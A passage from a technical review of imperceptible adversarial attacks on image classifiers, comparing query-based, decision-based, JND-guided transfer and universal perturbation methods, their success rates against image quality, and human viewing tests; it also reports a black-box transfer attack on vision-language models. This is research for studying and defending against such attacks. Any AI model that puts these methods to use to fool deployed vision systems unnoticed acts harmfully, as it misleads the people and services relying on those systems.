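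This choice of region is unrelated to masking and may even make changes easier to notice, since people tend to look at the main object. However, the perturbation covers a small area, and small patches can be hard to see. In the viewing test by Sen and colleagues, a change to a small rectangle in a cat photograph typically became noticeable only well above 13 levels, though the same patch on a plain wall might be visible at 13.

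Dividing blocks matters more than the choice of region. Dai, Liu and colleagues scored their images with most apparent distortion (MAD), a visibility measure, and counted a score of 30 or less as imperceptible. In a test on 1,000 pictures, 86.2% of attacks both fooled the network and met this limit. When the attack could search the whole picture, the success rate was still 79.6%, although the average number of queries rose from 1,958 to 2,563. Searching only outside the main object reduced the success rate to 57%.

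### Making distortion part of the score

Instead of closing areas, Li and Chen (2020), in *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks*, add the distortion to the loss that their attack minimises:

$$L = \max\Big(0,\; f_y - \max_{k \ne y} f_k\Big) + \lambda\, d(x, x+\delta).$$

Here $f_y$ is the target's score for the original label and $f_k$ is its score for any other label, so the first term reaches 0 when the label is about to change. The second term is a distortion measure, either $1-\mathrm{SSIM}$ or LPIPS, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$.

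The attack keeps a table of probabilities for every pixel. In the main version, a pixel can change by −13, 0 or 13 levels, by the same amount in all three colour channels. In each round, the attack redraws about 1% of the pixels according to these probabilities and queries the target. If the loss is lower than the best so far, the attack raises the probabilities of the values it just drew, and if the loss is higher, it lowers them. The attack needs only the value of the distortion measure, not its gradient, so a measure such as Watson's pooled JND error would also work.

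Their results on 1,000 ImageNet pictures show how the number of queries rises as the distortion falls. The target was ResNet-50, with at most 10,000 queries per picture:

| Weight on $1-\mathrm{SSIM}$ | Attack success rate | Average $1-\mathrm{SSIM}$ | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.091 | 356 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.076 | 401 |
| 100 | 97.4% | 0.036 | 1,395 |
| 200 | 92.2% | 0.025 | 2,534 |
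| Adjusted for each picture | 100% | 0.009 | 7,678 |

Compared with ignoring distortion, giving it a weight of 10 lowers it by 16% and takes 13% more queries, while lowering it by 90% takes almost 22 times as many queries. Using the same high weight for every picture makes the attack fail on some of them. Adjusting the weight lets difficult pictures keep more distortion and easy ones lose more.

A penalty helps only if the attack can choose changes that are less visible. Square Attack, a fast score-based method that changes square patches at random, fooled ResNet-50 after 62 queries on average, with a $1-\mathrm{SSIM}$ of 0.279. Adding the same penalty with a weight of 10 lowered $1-\mathrm{SSIM}$ only to 0.268. Square Attack changes nearly every pixel by the maximum amount, so it can move little noise out of smooth areas.

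Li and Chen also tried changing only the background. This still fooled ResNet-50 in 93.8% of cases, but the average number of queries rose from 401 to 3,775 and $1-\mathrm{SSIM}$ fell only from 0.076 to 0.069.

Ten viewers compared images from the version with adjusted weights against images from other attacks, in 100 trials each. They found this version's noise less noticeable 82.1% of the time and judged the two images equally distorted 10% of the time. This version used over 7,000 queries on average and most of the other attacks used far fewer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the method. It also measures which image looks less distorted, not whether anyone would notice the change in either.

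### When the target returns only a label

A decision-based attacker can't tell whether a change made the target slightly less confident. These attacks therefore search along the decision boundary, where the top label switches from one class to another. The Boundary Attack works as follows:

1. Start with random noise that the target labels wrongly, and move towards the original picture until the image is just on the wrong side of the boundary.
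2. Add a little random noise, then rescale the perturbation so that its l2 norm stays the same.
3. Move a small fraction of the way towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong. Otherwise, go back and draw new noise.

Every accepted round makes the perturbation smaller, and the attacker can stop at any point with a working adversarial example. In JND coordinates, where the change $\delta_i$ at each pixel is divided by that pixel's just-noticeable difference $J_i$, the attack would shrink $\sum_i (\delta_i/J_i)^2$ instead of the ordinary squared distance. It could then replace a change of 3 levels on the wall with a change of 8.8 levels in the gravel without increasing this sum.

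Guo, Frank and Weinberger restricted the noise in the second step to coarse patterns, choosing the frequency range separately for each picture. They counted an untargeted attack as successful when the typical change per pixel value fell to about 8 levels. This took a median of 1,128 queries with coarse noise and 4,020 with ordinary noise. Part of the saving came from sending one query per round instead of two. A typical change of 8 levels in coarse patterns could easily be visible in smooth areas, so this result doesn't show that the attack is faster at equal visibility.

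Coarse noise also helps the attacker when the target compresses every image as a JPEG before classifying it. In a test of this setup, the ordinary attack made no progress, but the low-frequency one still succeeded on most pictures. Compression removes much of the fine detail in which a frequency JND map would hide a perturbation.

Quan and colleagues came closest to the change of coordinates. They replace the l2 distance with

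$$\|M \odot (x_{adv} - x)\|_2,$$

where $x_{adv}$ is the altered image and $M$ contains a weight for each pixel. A filter that responds to changes of brightness in any direction first separates smooth areas from the rest. If more than 40% of the pixels in the surrounding patch also respond, the pixel counts as texture, and otherwise it counts as an edge. The weights are 1 for smooth areas, 0.5 for texture and 0.3 for edges.

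Each weight plays the same role as $1/J_i$ in the JND distance. A textured pixel can therefore change twice as much as a smooth one, and an edge pixel 3.3 times as much, while adding the same amount to the weighted distance. The researchers set these weights by hand. The larger allowance for texture is consistent with the JND models, in which texture hides noise, but the high allowance for edges conflicts with the edge protection in the model by Yang and colleagues.

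The weighted distance was tested with two decision-based attacks, SignOPT and HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA). SignOPT searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest to the original image. To compare a new direction with the current one, it moves along the new direction by the current direction's distance to the boundary and checks the label. If the label is the one the attacker wants, the boundary is closer in the new direction. HSJA sends the classifier noisy copies of an image on the boundary, uses their labels to estimate which way to move, and then returns to the boundary.

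The weights also change the random noise these attacks use to explore. The change of coordinates would divide each noise value by its weight. The printed SignOPT algorithm then squares the result, which would make every noise value positive. This is probably a misprint, so anyone rebuilding the attack should check it.

In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, using 100 pairs of images, the median results were:

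| Attack | Queries | SSIM, weighted distance | SSIM, l2 distance | PSNR, weighted distance | PSNR, l2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignOPT | 4,800 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 23.15 | 22.36 |
| SignOPT | 12,000 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 29.55 | 29.31 |
| HSJA | 4,800 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 19.95 | 20.11 |
| HSJA | 12,000 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 25.07 | 26.99 |

The weighting also reduces the number of queries needed to reach a given SSIM. SignOPT with the weighted distance reached an SSIM of 0.71 after 7,200 queries, which is higher than the l2 version reached after 12,000.

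In the last row of the table, the weighted version has a much better SSIM but a worse PSNR, which corresponds to about 56% more noise power in its perturbation. This can happen because PSNR depends only on the total noise, while SSIM also depends on where the noise is.

In a picture that is half smooth wall and half gravel, noise with a standard deviation of 11.4 levels everywhere gives a PSNR of 27.0 decibels. By the SSIM approximation above, SSIM is 0.31 on the wall and 0.93 in the gravel, for an average of 0.62. If the attack reduces the noise on the wall to 4 levels and raises it to 19.7 in the gravel, the PSNR falls to 25.1 decibels. The average SSIM still rises to 0.81, because the wall's increase to 0.79 is much larger than the gravel's drop to 0.83.

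Whether the second picture would look better to a person depends on how well the gravel hides 19.7 levels of noise. SSIM can't be used to answer the question about edges either, because a window that contains a sharp outline has high variance, and SSIM penalizes noise less there, just as the weights do. Quan and colleagues report that viewers also found the changes in their images less perceptible than those in images made with the other distances.

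When the researchers used SSIM itself as the distance in HSJA, the images had visible, unwanted textures and a low PSNR. Li and Chen avoid the worst of this by keeping a uniform bound of 13 levels alongside their SSIM penalty.

### Stand-ins for a JND map

None of these query attacks uses a JND map with measured visibility thresholds. They use simpler rules to decide where changes go, and some of the rules have nothing to do with human vision:

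| Attack | What decides where changes go | What limits their size |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA with DCT patterns | Effect on the target's probabilities | At most $\varepsilon^2$ added to the squared l2 norm per step |
| Low-frequency NES | Coarse patterns, to save queries | A uniform bound |
| Low-frequency Boundary Attack | Coarse patterns, to save queries | No fixed limit; the l2 norm shrinks |
| PQP | Pixels where SSIM changes least | SSIM of at least 0.95 |
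| Li and Chen | A penalty on SSIM or LPIPS | A uniform bound, plus the penalty |
| Saliency Attack | The main object and the effect on the target | A uniform bound |
| Quan and colleagues | Weights for smooth areas, texture and edges | No fixed limit; the weighted distance shrinks |

These rules mainly lack an absolute scale for each pixel. PQP, for example, lets the attack change 66% of the pixels in every picture, even one of clear sky. It would select the least sensitive parts of the sky, although noise might be visible in every part. The SSIM limit would eventually stop the attack, but SSIM is averaged over the whole picture, so it can stay high while a small area becomes visibly worse.

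The weights from Quan and colleagues have the same limitation. Doubling every weight would not change how the attack ranks images. The weights also ignore background brightness, so they treat smooth black and smooth grey areas alike, whereas the spatial JND formula gives them thresholds of 20 and 3 levels, respectively. Replacing $M$ with $1/J$ would turn this into a JND-guided attack on classifiers. Comparing the two versions at equal numbers of queries would test whether the measured thresholds improve on the three hand-set weights.

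### What extra queries buy

An attacker with queries to spare can use them to hide a perturbation only if the attack continues after the label changes. Dai, Liu and colleagues gave several untargeted attacks three different query limits and tested them on Inception-v3, using 10,000 ImageNet pictures. The middle columns give the share of pictures on which the attack fooled the network with a MAD score of 30 or less:

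| Attack | 3,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 30,000 queries | Success at 30,000, ignoring visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 13.6% | 30.2% | 46.0% | 100% |
| Li and Chen | 23.4% | 23.7% | 23.5% | 98.4% |
| Square Attack | 2.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| Saliency Attack | 79.8% | 85.8% | 87.5% | 94.8% |

The Boundary Attack improves steadily because it keeps shrinking the perturbation. Li and Chen's basic attack stops at the first wrong label, so a higher limit helps it only on images that the classifier still labels correctly. Their version with adjusted weights keeps looking for a less distorted image, but the flat results in this table suggest that Dai, Liu and colleagues tested the basic attack.

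Saliency Attack also stops at the first success, but it starts with small changes and adds more only when needed. It therefore succeeds less often overall than the other three, but far more of its successes meet the visibility limit.

The size of this advantage depends on the limit of 30. The researchers chose that limit after looking at Boundary Attack images with scores between 10 and 50 and judging that a score of 30 was roughly enough for a change to be imperceptible. The Boundary Attack spreads noise over the whole picture, whereas Saliency Attack changes a few small blocks, so a limit that suits one may be too strict or too lenient for the other.

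## How much attack success does invisibility cost?

A transfer attacker can't use extra queries to hide a perturbation, so making the image change less visible usually lowers the success rate. A just-noticeable-difference (JND) map reduces this loss of success only if it hides the perturbation better without weakening it too much.

### Two fair comparisons

Every transfer attack has a strength setting, such as epsilon or the JND multiplier. A higher setting fools more classifiers but makes the image look worse, so comparing two attacks at arbitrary settings can favour either one. For a fair comparison, researchers can adjust the settings until both attacks succeed equally often and then compare image quality, or match image quality and then compare success rates.

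Zhang, Qiao and colleagues did neither when they tested AdvJND, their white-box attack. They gave it the same epsilon as the ordinary attacks, 0.2 of the brightness range or 51 levels. The success rates, which are 100% minus the classifier's accuracy, were:

| Pictures | FGSM | FGSM with JND map | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with JND map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) | 87.1% | 70.5% | 94.3% | 83.4% |
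| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 91.0% | 90.8% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| MiniImageNet (larger photographs) | 56.4% | 41.5% | 98.7% | 97.6% |

These losses don't measure how much attack success is lost by making changes invisible, because attacks with the same epsilon can differ in strength. AdvJND allows the full epsilon only where the threshold is highest, and it divides any limit below half of epsilon by four. Few large limits remain in FashionMNIST's plain pictures of clothes, which probably explains why using the map lowered attack success by 11 to 17 points on that dataset.

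On MiniImageNet the iterative attack's success rate fell by only about 1 point, because the attack needs far fewer than 51 levels. It still succeeded 97.5% of the time with an epsilon of 0.08. The CIFAR-10 figures also include ordinary mistakes, since the network mislabelled 17% of those pictures before any attack.

Zhang, Qiao and colleagues did try to compare attacks at similar image quality. From example images, they judged that I-FGSM with an epsilon of 0.01 looked similar to AdvJND with an epsilon of 0.2. At those settings, AdvJND succeeded more often. The match is rough, and success against a network whose gradient the attacker knows is weak evidence of how well an attack transfers to other networks.

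### Equal success

Wang, Feng and colleagues made both fair comparisons. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all six targets labelled correctly, using Inception-v3 as the substitute. The ordinary attacks had an epsilon of 14 levels. The researchers then chose the strength of the spatial (SSA) and frequency (FSA) versions so that each succeeded at least as often as the ordinary attack on average:

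| Attack | Average success | Mean opinion score | FSIMc | NIQE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, uniform | 27.8% | 1.79 | 0.762 | 3.00 |
| FGSM, spatial JND | 27.8% | 2.88 | 0.814 | 2.66 |
| FGSM, frequency JND | 29.8% | 3.79 | 0.915 | 1.56 |
| MIM, uniform | 38.6% | 2.12 | 0.815 | 2.40 |
| MIM, spatial JND | 38.8% | 3.17 | 0.855 | 2.06 |
| MIM, frequency JND | 39.5% | 3.80 | 0.928 | 1.57 |
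| DIM, uniform | 49.5% | 2.15 | 0.816 | 2.43 |
| DIM, spatial JND | 50.3% | 3.15 | 0.851 | 2.11 |
| DIM, frequency JND | 50.5% | 3.58 | 0.921 | 1.68 |

The maps improved every quality measure for every base attack. Success rates were also slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance, since a rate near 50% on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about 3 points.

On the opinion scale, 2 means disturbing artefacts, 3 acceptable distortion, 4 slight distortion and 5 almost imperceptible distortion. The spatial map therefore moved the DIM images from "disturbing" to "acceptable", and the frequency map moved them to about halfway between "acceptable" and "slight". None of the attacks averaged 4, so at these success rates the maps made the images look better but did not make the perturbations invisible.

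### Equal quality

For the second comparison, the researchers lowered epsilon in the ordinary attacks until their images had about the same FSIMc as the JND versions. The JND versions then succeeded more often:

| Base attack | Gain from the spatial map | Gain from the frequency map |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.9 points | 10.1 points |
| MIM | 3.0 points | 11.5 points |
| DIM | 4.5 points | 13.1 points |

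By subtraction, ordinary DIM would fool the targets about 37% of the time at the same image quality as the frequency version, which fooled them 50.5% of the time. At the spatial version's quality, it would fool them about 46% of the time. A straight line between the results of separate DIM tests at epsilons of 10 and 14 also gives 46% at the spatial version's FSIMc of 0.851.

Both gains depend on using FSIMc to measure quality, and viewers' ratings did not always agree with it. Ordinary MIM and spatial FGSM have almost the same FSIMc, 0.815 and 0.814, but viewers rated them 2.12 and 2.88. If this difference means that FSIMc is too low for JND images, the gain from the spatial map at equal visibility is larger than it appears in the table. However, viewers rated the FGSM and MIM images in separate series, so the spatial FGSM images may have scored well partly because the ordinary FGSM images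 in the same series looked so bad.

### Is the better quality free?

Wang, Feng and colleagues say that their method improves quality "for free", because average success doesn't fall. For the frequency attack, that average hides a shift from one kind of target to another. Three of the six targets had ordinary training, while the other three had also trained on adversarial examples. Averaging each group separately gives:

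| Attack | Ordinarily trained targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, uniform | 33.5% | 22.0% |
| FGSM, spatial JND | 34.5% | 21.1% |
| FGSM, frequency JND | 28.4% | 31.2% |
| MIM, uniform | 49.2% | 28.0% |
| MIM, spatial JND | 48.8% | 28.7% |
| MIM, frequency JND | 42.3% | 36.7% |
| DIM, uniform | 66.9% | 32.1% |
| DIM, spatial JND | 66.5% | 34.1% |
| DIM, frequency JND | 55.2% | 45.8% |

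The frequency version of DIM succeeds nearly 12 percentage points less often than uniform DIM against ordinarily trained networks, but nearly 14 points more often against adversarially trained ones. These differences nearly cancel in the overall average because the test used three networks of each kind. With four ordinary networks and two adversarially trained ones, and the same success rates within each group, uniform DIM would average 55.3% and the frequency version 52.1%.

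The shift may have occurred because the adversarially trained networks learned to resist noise that moves every pixel by the same amount. The frequency attack instead changes each DCT coefficient in proportion to its gradient. Wang, Feng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The spatial attack has no such shift. Its success stays within about 2 points of the uniform attack's for both kinds of target, so "free" describes it better, although it improves the images less.

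The researchers also tuned the multipliers on the targets themselves, picking values that matched the success rates. An attacker without access to the target can't do this and has to guess. If the guess is too low, the attack succeeds less often, and if it is too high, the images look worse than necessary.

The comparison also doesn't show how often the attack would succeed if it kept every change within the JND map's thresholds. In the main DIM test, the spatial attack could change a pixel by up to 2.35 times its threshold. Lowering that multiplier to 1.75 reduced average success from 50.3% to 44.4% and raised FSIMc from 0.851 to 0.896. Extending the straight line through these two results to a multiplier of 1 gives a success rate of about 37%. The true rate is probably lower, because the line stays above zero even at a multiplier of zero, where the attack can't change the image.

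Attack success can fall quickly as the perturbation gets weaker. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) reports results for an ordinary attack computed on ResNet-50 and tried on DenseNet-121, another convolutional network. The attack succeeded 43.4% of the time with a bound of 16 levels, 15.4% with 8 and 5.2% with 4. Each halving of the bound removed about two thirds of the successes, while SSIM rose from 0.60 to 0.79 and then to 0.86.

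Image quality can improve without a loss of attack success when the original attack wastes part of its perturbation. *Adversarial Example Soups* (2024) also claims an improvement "for free", but uses no vision model. It averages several adversarial versions of the same picture. Changes that differ between versions partly cancel out, so the averaged image is less noisy, and it also transfers better. An improvement over an ordinary attack is therefore weak evidence that the JND map is the best way to distribute the perturbation.

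### Universal perturbations

Deng and Karam measured fooling rates on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The fooling rate differs slightly from the attack success rate because it is the share of all images whose predicted label the perturbation changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

An ordinary universal perturbation with a bound of 10 levels had a fooling rate of 84.2% against ResNet-50, the network used to compute it. The frequency-tuned version reached 84.9% with only the middle band of DCT patterns, 91.7% with the middle and high bands, and 93.6% with all three. The low or high band alone did much worse than the middle band alone.

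These are white-box results. Deng and Karam also tried each perturbation on four other convolutional networks, but the averages that they print include the network used to compute it. For ResNet-152 this gives 57.2% for the uniform perturbation and 75.0% for the middle and high bands. Leaving out the source network gives the true black-box averages:

| Source network | Uniform | Middle band | Middle and high bands | All bands |
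|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 47.3% | 53.4% | 55.2% | 53.9% |
| VGG-19 | 47.8% | 53.1% | 55.5% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.1% | 59.0% | 62.4% | 63.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 52.3% | 58.0% | 71.3% | 69.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 48.4% | 55.4% | 58.2% | 55.8% |

The correction lowers the averages by about 6 points but hardly changes the gain of the middle and high bands over the uniform perturbation. Over the five source networks, that gain is 10.1 points in the printed averages and 10.6 in the corrected ones. It is largest for ResNet-152, at 19 points, and is 8 to 10 points for the others.

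Adding the low band, which produces patches of false colour, raised the fooling rate on every source network but lowered the average rate on other networks in four of the five rows. An attacker who wants the attack to work on other networks can therefore usually leave out this band, the one people see most easily, without lowering the average fooling rate.

Neither fair comparison is possible here, because Deng and Karam judged visibility by looking at example images. They found the version using all bands about as visible as the uniform perturbation, and the version using only the middle and high bands nearly imperceptible. If they are right, the second version is both less visible and more successful than the uniform perturbation. But their limits apply to DCT coefficients, so the perturbation may contain more total noise than a uniform one with a bound of 10. Some of the extra success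 could come from that added noise rather than from better placement.

The choice of base attack also matters, because the JND limits greatly improved an older attack, UAP, but did not put it clearly ahead of newer ones. NAG, a competing method that trains a generator network to produce universal perturbations, has a published fooling rate of 90.4% on GoogLeNet, compared with 85.8% for the frequency-tuned perturbation with all bands. Deng and Karam also tested iPGD, which updates a universal perturbation on small batches of images. Their own perturbation reduced the average accuracy of four networks to 16.5%, compared with 19.7% for iPGD, but iPGD was stronger on two of the four.

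### When a JND budget strengthens an attack

Whether a JND map costs success depends on where the classifier is sensitive. Under the linear approximation used above for query attacks, a JND budget raises the error by up to $\sum_i J_i|g_i|$, where $J_i$ is the limit for pixel value $i$ and $|g_i|$ the size of its gradient. For $n$ pixel values, this sum splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i\,|g_i| = n\,\bar{J}\,\overline{|g|} + n\,\mathrm{Cov}(J,|g|),$$

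where the bars denote averages. The first part is the increase from a uniform bound equal to the average limit. The second is the gain or loss from the map, and its sign depends on how the limits correlate with the classifier's sensitivity.

Suppose a picture has four pixels, two smooth ones with a JND of 2 levels and two textured ones with a JND of 8. The average is 5, so a uniform bound of 5 levels uses the same total budget. The increase in the error is then:

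| Gradient sizes | JND limits of 2, 2, 8, 8 | Uniform bound of 5 | Uniform bound of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 3, 3 | 52 | 40 | 16 |
| 1, 3, 1, 3 | 40 | 40 | 16 |
| 3, 3, 1, 1 | 28 | 40 | 16 |

In the first row, the classifier relies mostly on texture, and the JND limits make the attack 30% stronger. In the middle row, the classifier's sensitivity is unrelated to the JND thresholds, and the limits don't change the attack's strength. In the last row, the classifier relies mostly on the smooth pixels, and the limits make the attack 30% weaker.

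But a uniform bound of 5 changes the smooth pixels by 2.5 times their threshold. To keep every pixel within its JND, the uniform bound must be 2, as in the last column, and then the attack with JND limits is stronger in every row. If the map is right and the attacker stays below every threshold, a JND budget can't be weaker than a uniform one, because it allows at least as much change at every pixel. The correlation determines whether using the map reduces success compared with a visible uniform attack of the same average size.

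For a transfer attack, the formula needs one more factor. The attacker takes the direction of each change from the substitute, and it is sometimes wrong for the target. With $s_i = 1$ where the two networks agree and $s_i = -1$ where they don't, the increase in the target's error is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i\,|g_i|\,s_i,$$

where $g_i$ is now the target's gradient. A JND map gives agreement in textured areas more weight. In the first row of the table, a wrong direction at one smooth pixel reduces the increase from 52 to 48, but a wrong direction at one textured pixel reduces it to 4. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, so single errors average out. If two networks agree less on texture than on smooth shapes, however, the map will transfer worse than the substitute's gradients suggest.

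The multipliers that Wang, Feng and colleagues chose give a rough idea of the correlation. Their spatial attacks succeeded as often as attacks with a uniform bound of 14 levels when the multiplier was 2.2 to 2.35. If equal success means an equal increase in the error, the average threshold, weighted by each pixel's effect on the target, was 14 divided by the multiplier, or 6.0 to 6.4 levels. If the plain average in the same photographs was below 6 levels, the networks were more sensitive in textured areas. The researchers don't report the plain average, but anyone who rebuilds the maps could calculate it in minutes.

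DCT patterns with higher visibility thresholds are probably less effective at fooling ordinarily trained networks. The finest patterns have the highest thresholds, but Guo, Frank and Weinberger fooled ResNet-50 most often with coarse noise. This would fit the frequency attack's loss of success on such networks, but only loosely, because the attack multiplies each threshold by the gradient and so doesn't use its full allowance on the finest patterns.

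### Newer attacks and transformers

Wang, Feng and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, as did Deng and Karam. Their results may not hold for vision transformers because the gradients change with the network, although the JND map, which depends on the picture and the viewer, does not. More recent work gives better estimates of how much invisibility reduces attack success, but mostly for attacks without a JND map.

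Dai and colleagues argue that success and invisibility conflict less than most tests suggest. Those tests usually give every attack the same bound, an epsilon of 16 levels, and at that bound a stronger attack fools more networks but also leaves more visible noise. However, a stronger attack can reach the same success rate with a smaller bound. When the researchers varied epsilon from 2 to 32 levels and compared attacks at equal success rates, the stronger ones scored at least as well on almost all measures of image quality.

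This removes much of the trade-off between success and image quality across different attacks, but within each attack, raising epsilon still increases success and lowers quality. ST, an add-on for transfer attacks by Dai and colleagues, improved LPIPS by 17% and NIQE by 14% on average with epsilon at 16 levels, with no loss of success. Zhang, Tan and colleagues report an 8% reduction in LPIPS for PS Attack, which clips the perturbation to a JND map, but they compared it with other attacks, so the 17% and 8% can't be used to rank the two methods.

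Four of the seven targets in Dai and colleagues' main experiments use transformer designs. Their headline success rate is an average over all seven and the substitute, a ResNet-50, so it doesn't show how much making the changes less visible reduces success against transformers alone. They report that ST brought similar improvements with other substitutes, including a vision transformer, but ST uses no JND map.

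Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAD*, measured what a nearly invisible perturbation costs in transfer. Their attack splits the change into many small steps, using equations from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. More steps give a fainter perturbation. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, the average results on three other convolutional networks were:

| Number of steps | Success on ResNet-50 | Average transfer success | PSNR |
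|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 41.6% | 34.6 dB |
| 100 | 100% | 22.8% | 46.0 dB |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 18.7% | 51.8 dB |

Making the perturbation fainter barely reduced the attack's success on the substitute model, but it cut transfer success by more than half. Most of that drop came between 10 and 100 steps. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps cut the noise power by nearly three quarters and lowered transfer success by only 4 more percentage points. The remaining 18.7% may include ordinary mistakes, if Li, He and colleagues counted images that the target models had already mislabelled before the attack.

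They did attack a transformer directly, with full access to its internals. Their 1,000-step attack fooled both Swin-Base, a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, 100% of the time, at PSNRs of 50.6 and 48.6 decibels respectively. Fooling the transformer thus took slightly less noise than fooling ConvNeXt-Base, but slightly more than fooling ResNet-50.

Other low-visibility attacks were less reliable when the architecture changed. SSAH, which hides its changes in the image's fine detail, succeeded 99.7% of the time on ResNet-50 and 96.3% on Swin-Base. Its success rate fell to 84.6% on ConvNeXt-Base and 49.8% on VisionMamba-Small, a newer type of network that is neither convolutional nor a transformer. An attack that hides well and works on one network can need a different kind of change to work on another, as the correlation argument would predict.

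Attack success can also drop steeply when image quality must stay very high. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) blends the outputs of several standard attacks, with weights chosen to favour both success and a high SSIM. Against an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, one round of blending averaged 52% success at an SSIM of 0.985 over five tests, four of which added a further defence. A second round raised success to 99% but lowered SSIM to 0.946.

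These are white-box results, but the images also transferred well. With three rounds, examples made on that network fooled two other adversarially trained networks 85% of the time on average, at an SSIM of 0.944. All the pictures were tiny, and the method does not estimate what a person can detect.

Targeted transfer to transformers is much harder. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) plants evidence for the chosen wrong label in many parts of the picture at once. Against three transformer-based networks, this raised the average success rate from 0.6% to 1.0% in the weakest case and from 2.8% to 7.7% in the strongest. The attack succeeded much less often against ViT and PiT than against Visformer. At such low rates, an attacker has almost no success to give up for invisibility.

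*SEGA* (2025), a transfer attack, still uses a JND map to remove changes where people would notice them, but it targets networks that predict image quality. A direct test on transformer classifiers such as ViT and Swin would run the same strong base attack with a uniform bound and with a JND map, then compare attack success at equal image quality.

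## Do people really fail to see these changes?

Researchers who call a perturbation imperceptible may have any of three tests in mind. In a comparison test, a viewer sees the altered image and the original together and tries to tell them apart. In a flagging test, the viewer sees only one image and decides whether it has been altered. In a quality rating, the viewer scores how good the image looks.

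The hardest test for an attacker to pass is a side-by-side comparison of the altered photograph and its original. If people can't tell the two apart, they can't reliably flag the altered one alone either. But a wall that has turned slightly green may be obvious next to the original and look ordinary without it. Ratings of image quality measure something different, since a grainy snapshot can score badly even if nobody has altered it.

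JND thresholds belong with the comparison test because they come from experiments in which viewers looked for an added pattern on a known background. Papers on attacks often use "imperceptible" in a different sense. Dai's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks in Images*, which includes Saliency Attack, says that how to define and evaluate imperceptibility is an open question. It describes human imperceptibility in terms of whether people can recognise adversarial examples among real-world images, which is closer to flagging.

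### Ratings with the original in view

Wang, Feng and colleagues asked 10 volunteers to rate 50 images from each attack. The volunteers saw each altered image with its original for two seconds and scored the altered image's quality from 1 to 5. They could compare the two images, but they did not report whether they saw a difference.

The frequency version of MIM had the best average rating, 3.80, which is below the 4 that volunteers gave when they noticed slight distortion. For an average of 3.80, at least 30% of the ratings must have been below 5. That minimum assumes that everyone who saw distortion gave the lowest possible score. If they all gave a 3 instead, the share would be 60%. A 5 means "almost imperceptible" distortion, so even a perfect average wouldn't prove that nobody could see the change.

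Two seconds is also a short time to search a photograph for faint noise. Longer viewing might lower the scores, and so might letting people switch between the two images in the same place, which makes small differences flicker. Sen and colleagues allowed this switching in their comparison test, but they used artificial patches instead of real attacks.

The viewing tests by Li and Chen and by Quan and colleagues ranked attacks against each other, so they don't show whether people could see the changes.

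### Judging one image alone

A test in which viewers flag altered images also needs to include clean ones. A viewer who calls every image altered will catch every attack, and only the false alarms on clean images show that this viewer isn't distinguishing between the two.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, included such a test. Their transfer attack, M-Attack-V2, targets vision-language models, which describe pictures and answer questions about them. It uses a uniform bound and no JND map. Participants labelled 25 altered and 25 clean images, in random order, as "perturbed" or "clean". The first two columns of results are averages over 10 groups of users, and the last is an estimate calculated from them:

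| Uniform bound | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Estimated forced-choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 levels | 42% | 2% | 70% to 90% |
| 8 levels | 27.4% | 6.9% | 61% to 73% |

The low estimate assumes that a viewer either sees a change or doesn't. Under this assumption, after correcting for the 2% false alarm rate, viewers saw the change in 41% of the altered images at 16 levels. In a forced choice between a clean and an altered image, they would guess on the other 59% and score 70% overall.

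The high estimate comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that every image gives the viewer a weaker or stronger impression of being altered. The viewer flags an image only if the impression passes a personal cutoff. If the impressions follow normal curves of equal width, the distance between the averages for clean and altered images, in standard deviations, is

$$d' = z(0.42) - z(0.02) = -0.20 + 2.05 = 1.85,$$

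where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The forced-choice score is then the share of the normal curve below $d'/\sqrt{2}$, which is 90%.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that 58% of the altered images at 16 levels pass the human check. That figure is correct as a measure of how often people flag images, but their participants used the label "perturbed" very sparingly and may have had doubts about many images that they passed. In a forced-choice test, where 75% correct is a common threshold, the changes at 16 levels could be well above the just noticeable difference, while those at 8 levels are probably a little below it. Reducing the bound from 16 to 8 levels lowered the attack's success rate against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 68% to 44%.

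In a second test, Zhao and colleagues showed 10 people 40 images, 10 from each of four attacks with a bound of 16 levels. They told the participants that exactly half of the images were perturbed and asked them to pick the perturbed ones, but all 40 were. The results therefore had to average about 50%, so they can be used to compare the attacks but not to measure how often people detect perturbations. Participants picked 84% of the images from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA and about 30% from each of M-Attack-V2 and its predecessor. They picked SSA-CWA's images far less often than AnyAttack's even though SSA-CWA's perturbations were slightly larger in both the l1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the l2 norm.

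A larger flagging test gave a very different result at 8 levels. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, mainly propose a way to train classifiers, but they also tested which perturbations people notice, using 330 participants recruited online. Each person judged 10 bird photographs in five versions, one clean and the others perturbed within uniform bounds of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. People did poorly at 1 and 2 levels, but caught more than half of the perturbed images at 4 and over 80% at 8.

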